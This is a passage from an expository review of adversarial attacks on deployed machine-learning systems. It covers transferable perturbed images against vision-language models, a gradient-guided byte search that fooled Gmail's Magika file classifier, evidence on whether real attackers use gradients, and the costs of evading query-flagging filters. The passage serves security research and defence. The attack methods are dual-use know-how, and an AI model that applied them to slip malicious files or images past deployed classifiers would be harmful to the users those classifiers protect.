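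The attack has other weaknesses. With the noise limited to 4/255, it almost never made a model give the chosen name. At 8/255 the noise is sometimes visible, and a long answer can reveal the attack by naming the target. However, an attacker can try several versions from a private account and publish only the one that works.

Because the gradients came from the public CLIP models, a company can't protect itself from this attack by hiding its own gradients, distorting its model's confidences or watching for series of similar queries.

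Zhang and colleagues think the images transfer because they contain features of the target that many models recognise. They started one image from random pixels and moved it towards the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with legible pieces of the words. If this is typical, a whole family of models shares the weakness, and keeping one model's weights secret does little to protect it.

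### A malware scanner in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on part of Gmail's defence against malicious attachments. A small network called Magika identifies each file's type, and Gmail then sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

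Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same weights, so anyone could compute the gradient. But a file's bytes are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attack can't change them by tiny amounts the way PGD changes pixels. The researchers therefore combined gradients with direct search. The attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that seem to matter most, tries many random values for them, and keeps whichever change works best when Magika classifies the result.

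Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. The researchers changed at most 13 of those bytes and fooled it 90% of the time on seven common file types, without breaking the files. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. They sent only one file, which also had to get past some simpler checks, so the experiment shows that the whole system could fail but not how often.

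Nasr and colleagues also describe an attacker who uses the same loop but chooses the changes at random instead of by gradient. A rough count suggests that someone with a copy of Magika could manage without the gradient. A program could test all 1,536 × 255, or about 392,000, ways to change one byte, keep the best and repeat. Each step would be at least as good as one that tests only a sample. Thirteen steps would take about 5 million runs of a small network, which an attacker could do on their own computer but not by sending emails. In this case the gradient mainly saves time, and having the model matters more.

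Several defences left the attacker with a different model from the one in use. When the researchers retrained Magika from a different random start, attacks made on one copy and limited to 10 bytes fooled the other only 35% of the time. An attacker could regain most of the lost success rate by training more copies and making attacks that fooled all of them.

Google adopted a defence that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network, using one round of the encryption standard AES. Even an attacker with large resources then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still break the defence by obtaining the key and weights, or by searching with enough queries. Changing a large number of bytes at random also caused errors. The defence makes attacks harder to transfer, which was the immediate problem, but it does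 not make the network robust.

### What attackers have been seen doing

At a 2022 seminar on machine-learning security, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines this claim in three case studies.

The first was a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, it could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues found that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades, and no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

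However, this sample would probably have missed the most successful attacks, because it contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. Many attacks in the research literature produce errors with very high confidence, and a page that the detector confidently accepted would not have been included.

The second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The result is also delayed, so a spammer may not know which attempt the system caught or whether machine learning was involved, and a query-based search depends on that information.

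The third was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams chose their changes using only their knowledge of phishing, without gradients.

These cases support the paper's title, but they don't show that criminals use evolutionary algorithms or random squares. The attackers mostly relied on experience, and someone with a trick that already works has little reason to run an optimizer.

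Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and found that most were academic work or tests by security researchers. Two of the tests resemble attacks described earlier:

- Researchers worked out which pieces of text the antivirus program Cylance associated with harmless software, and added them to malicious files.
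- Researchers found information that the company Proofpoint's spam filter had left in the emails it processed. They used it to train a copy of the filter, then made emails on the copy that fooled the original.

The clearest crime among the eight was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. The thieves used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a facial recognition check, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. They fooled the deployed model by impersonating real people, not by finding a weakness in how it handled pixels.

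Raff and colleagues left out cases that involved only human effort, such as when users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Their list therefore can't show how common attacks by guesswork are.

Nasr and colleagues write that there are "very few cases" of real adversaries using gradients to harm a working system, and offer their own case as one where it would make sense. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described real-world use of attacks like theirs as a future possibility. They mention a real incident from late 2025, in which people prompted Grok to produce millions of sexualised images, but there is no indication that those users needed perturbed images.

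### How much access outsiders have

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% said outsiders could both submit inputs and see the model itself, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% said outsiders could submit inputs but not see the model. Attacks that don't need the target's gradient therefore fit about eight times as many of these systems.

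The next table compares the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that 11 published attacks needed at a minimum.

| Queries | Share of respondents | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

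The rows add up to 24.1% of respondents allowing at least 1,000 queries and 28.9% allowing at least 100, so cutting an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 would bring few more systems within reach. Getting well below 100 might matter more, because another 15.5% of respondents allowed some queries but fewer than 100.

These descriptions are self-reported, and the sample leans towards Europe and North America. Most of the systems probably don't classify photographs. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, whereas a colour photograph can have hundreds of thousands. Smaller inputs should make direct search easier, although an attacker may be able to change only a few values in a real input such as a loan application.

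Network intrusion detectors are internal systems that outsiders can't query, as elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. Attackers would have to rely on transfer or guesswork. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), earlier reviews of attacks on these detectors ignored that modern models change over time. A long search works less well if the operator retrains the model halfway through.

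### The cost of being caught

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that some queries to a security system carry more risk for the attacker than others, a difference that a simple query count ignores. When someone tries to get a forbidden picture past a filter, each query that the filter recognises as forbidden can get the account slowed down or closed. The filter's ordinary answer is enough to trigger this, without a separate detector that compares queries.

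Label-only attacks have this problem because they work close to the boundary between two labels, where many of their test images fall on the side that gets flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several of these attacks and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the new versions needed only moderately more queries in total, but others needed far more.

The trade can be worthwhile. Suppose, for example, that queries cost $2.40 per 1,000, the service closes an account after ten flagged queries, and a new account costs $1.

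| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost of queries | Cost of accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 5,000 | $24 | $500 | $524 |
| Redesigned | 20,000 | 1,000 | $48 | $100 | $148 |

The redesigned attack uses twice as many queries as the original but costs less than a third as much. The original would be cheaper if accounts were free.

Attackers also have to consider time. In the phishing contest, the team that used the fewest queries submitted its solution last, while the team that came third submitted first. A criminal whose phishing page will be online for only a few days may prefer the faster approach. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote a practitioner who thinks that finding an adversarial example takes much less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing obvious in common.

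Research papers rarely report such costs. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a price in dollars, and none counted people's time.

### What missing incidents can show

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. Such attacks were therefore unlikely to be causing frequent, obvious harm at the time. The lack of reported incidents also helps explain why companies prioritized other threats.

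An attack's absence from an incident database doesn't show that nobody used it. An attack is recorded only if someone notices it, works out the cause and reports it. A successful perturbed image looks like an ordinary picture, and the victim sees only that the model made a mistake, as models often do. Even with the image, an investigator might not be able to tell whether its maker had followed a gradient, searched by query or been lucky. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that real attackers may compute gradients and that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

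A random sample of successful attacks would give better evidence. If investigators examined 300 of them, could always recognise an image or file made with gradients, and found none, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of successful attacks used gradients. The pages in the phishing study weren't a random sample of successful attacks, and there is no reliable test for the use of gradients.

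The lack of recorded attacks matters for decisions about defence. Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to train robust models, based partly on a simple calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, and a share $p$ of its inputs are attacks that always succeed. A robust model handles attacks as well as any other input but is less accurate by $z$. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

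$$z = Ap$$

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting the cost of training it. But an attacker's errors may cost more than ordinary ones. If they cost $k$ times as much, the same reasoning gives

$$z = \frac{Akp}{1 - p + kp}$$

With $k = 10$, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises from just under 1 percentage point to 8.7 points. The calculation favors robust models, because real ones do much worse on attacks than on ordinary inputs. It also requires a value for $p$, which nobody can estimate well from incident reports and which could rise quickly if attackers found a profitable use for these methods.
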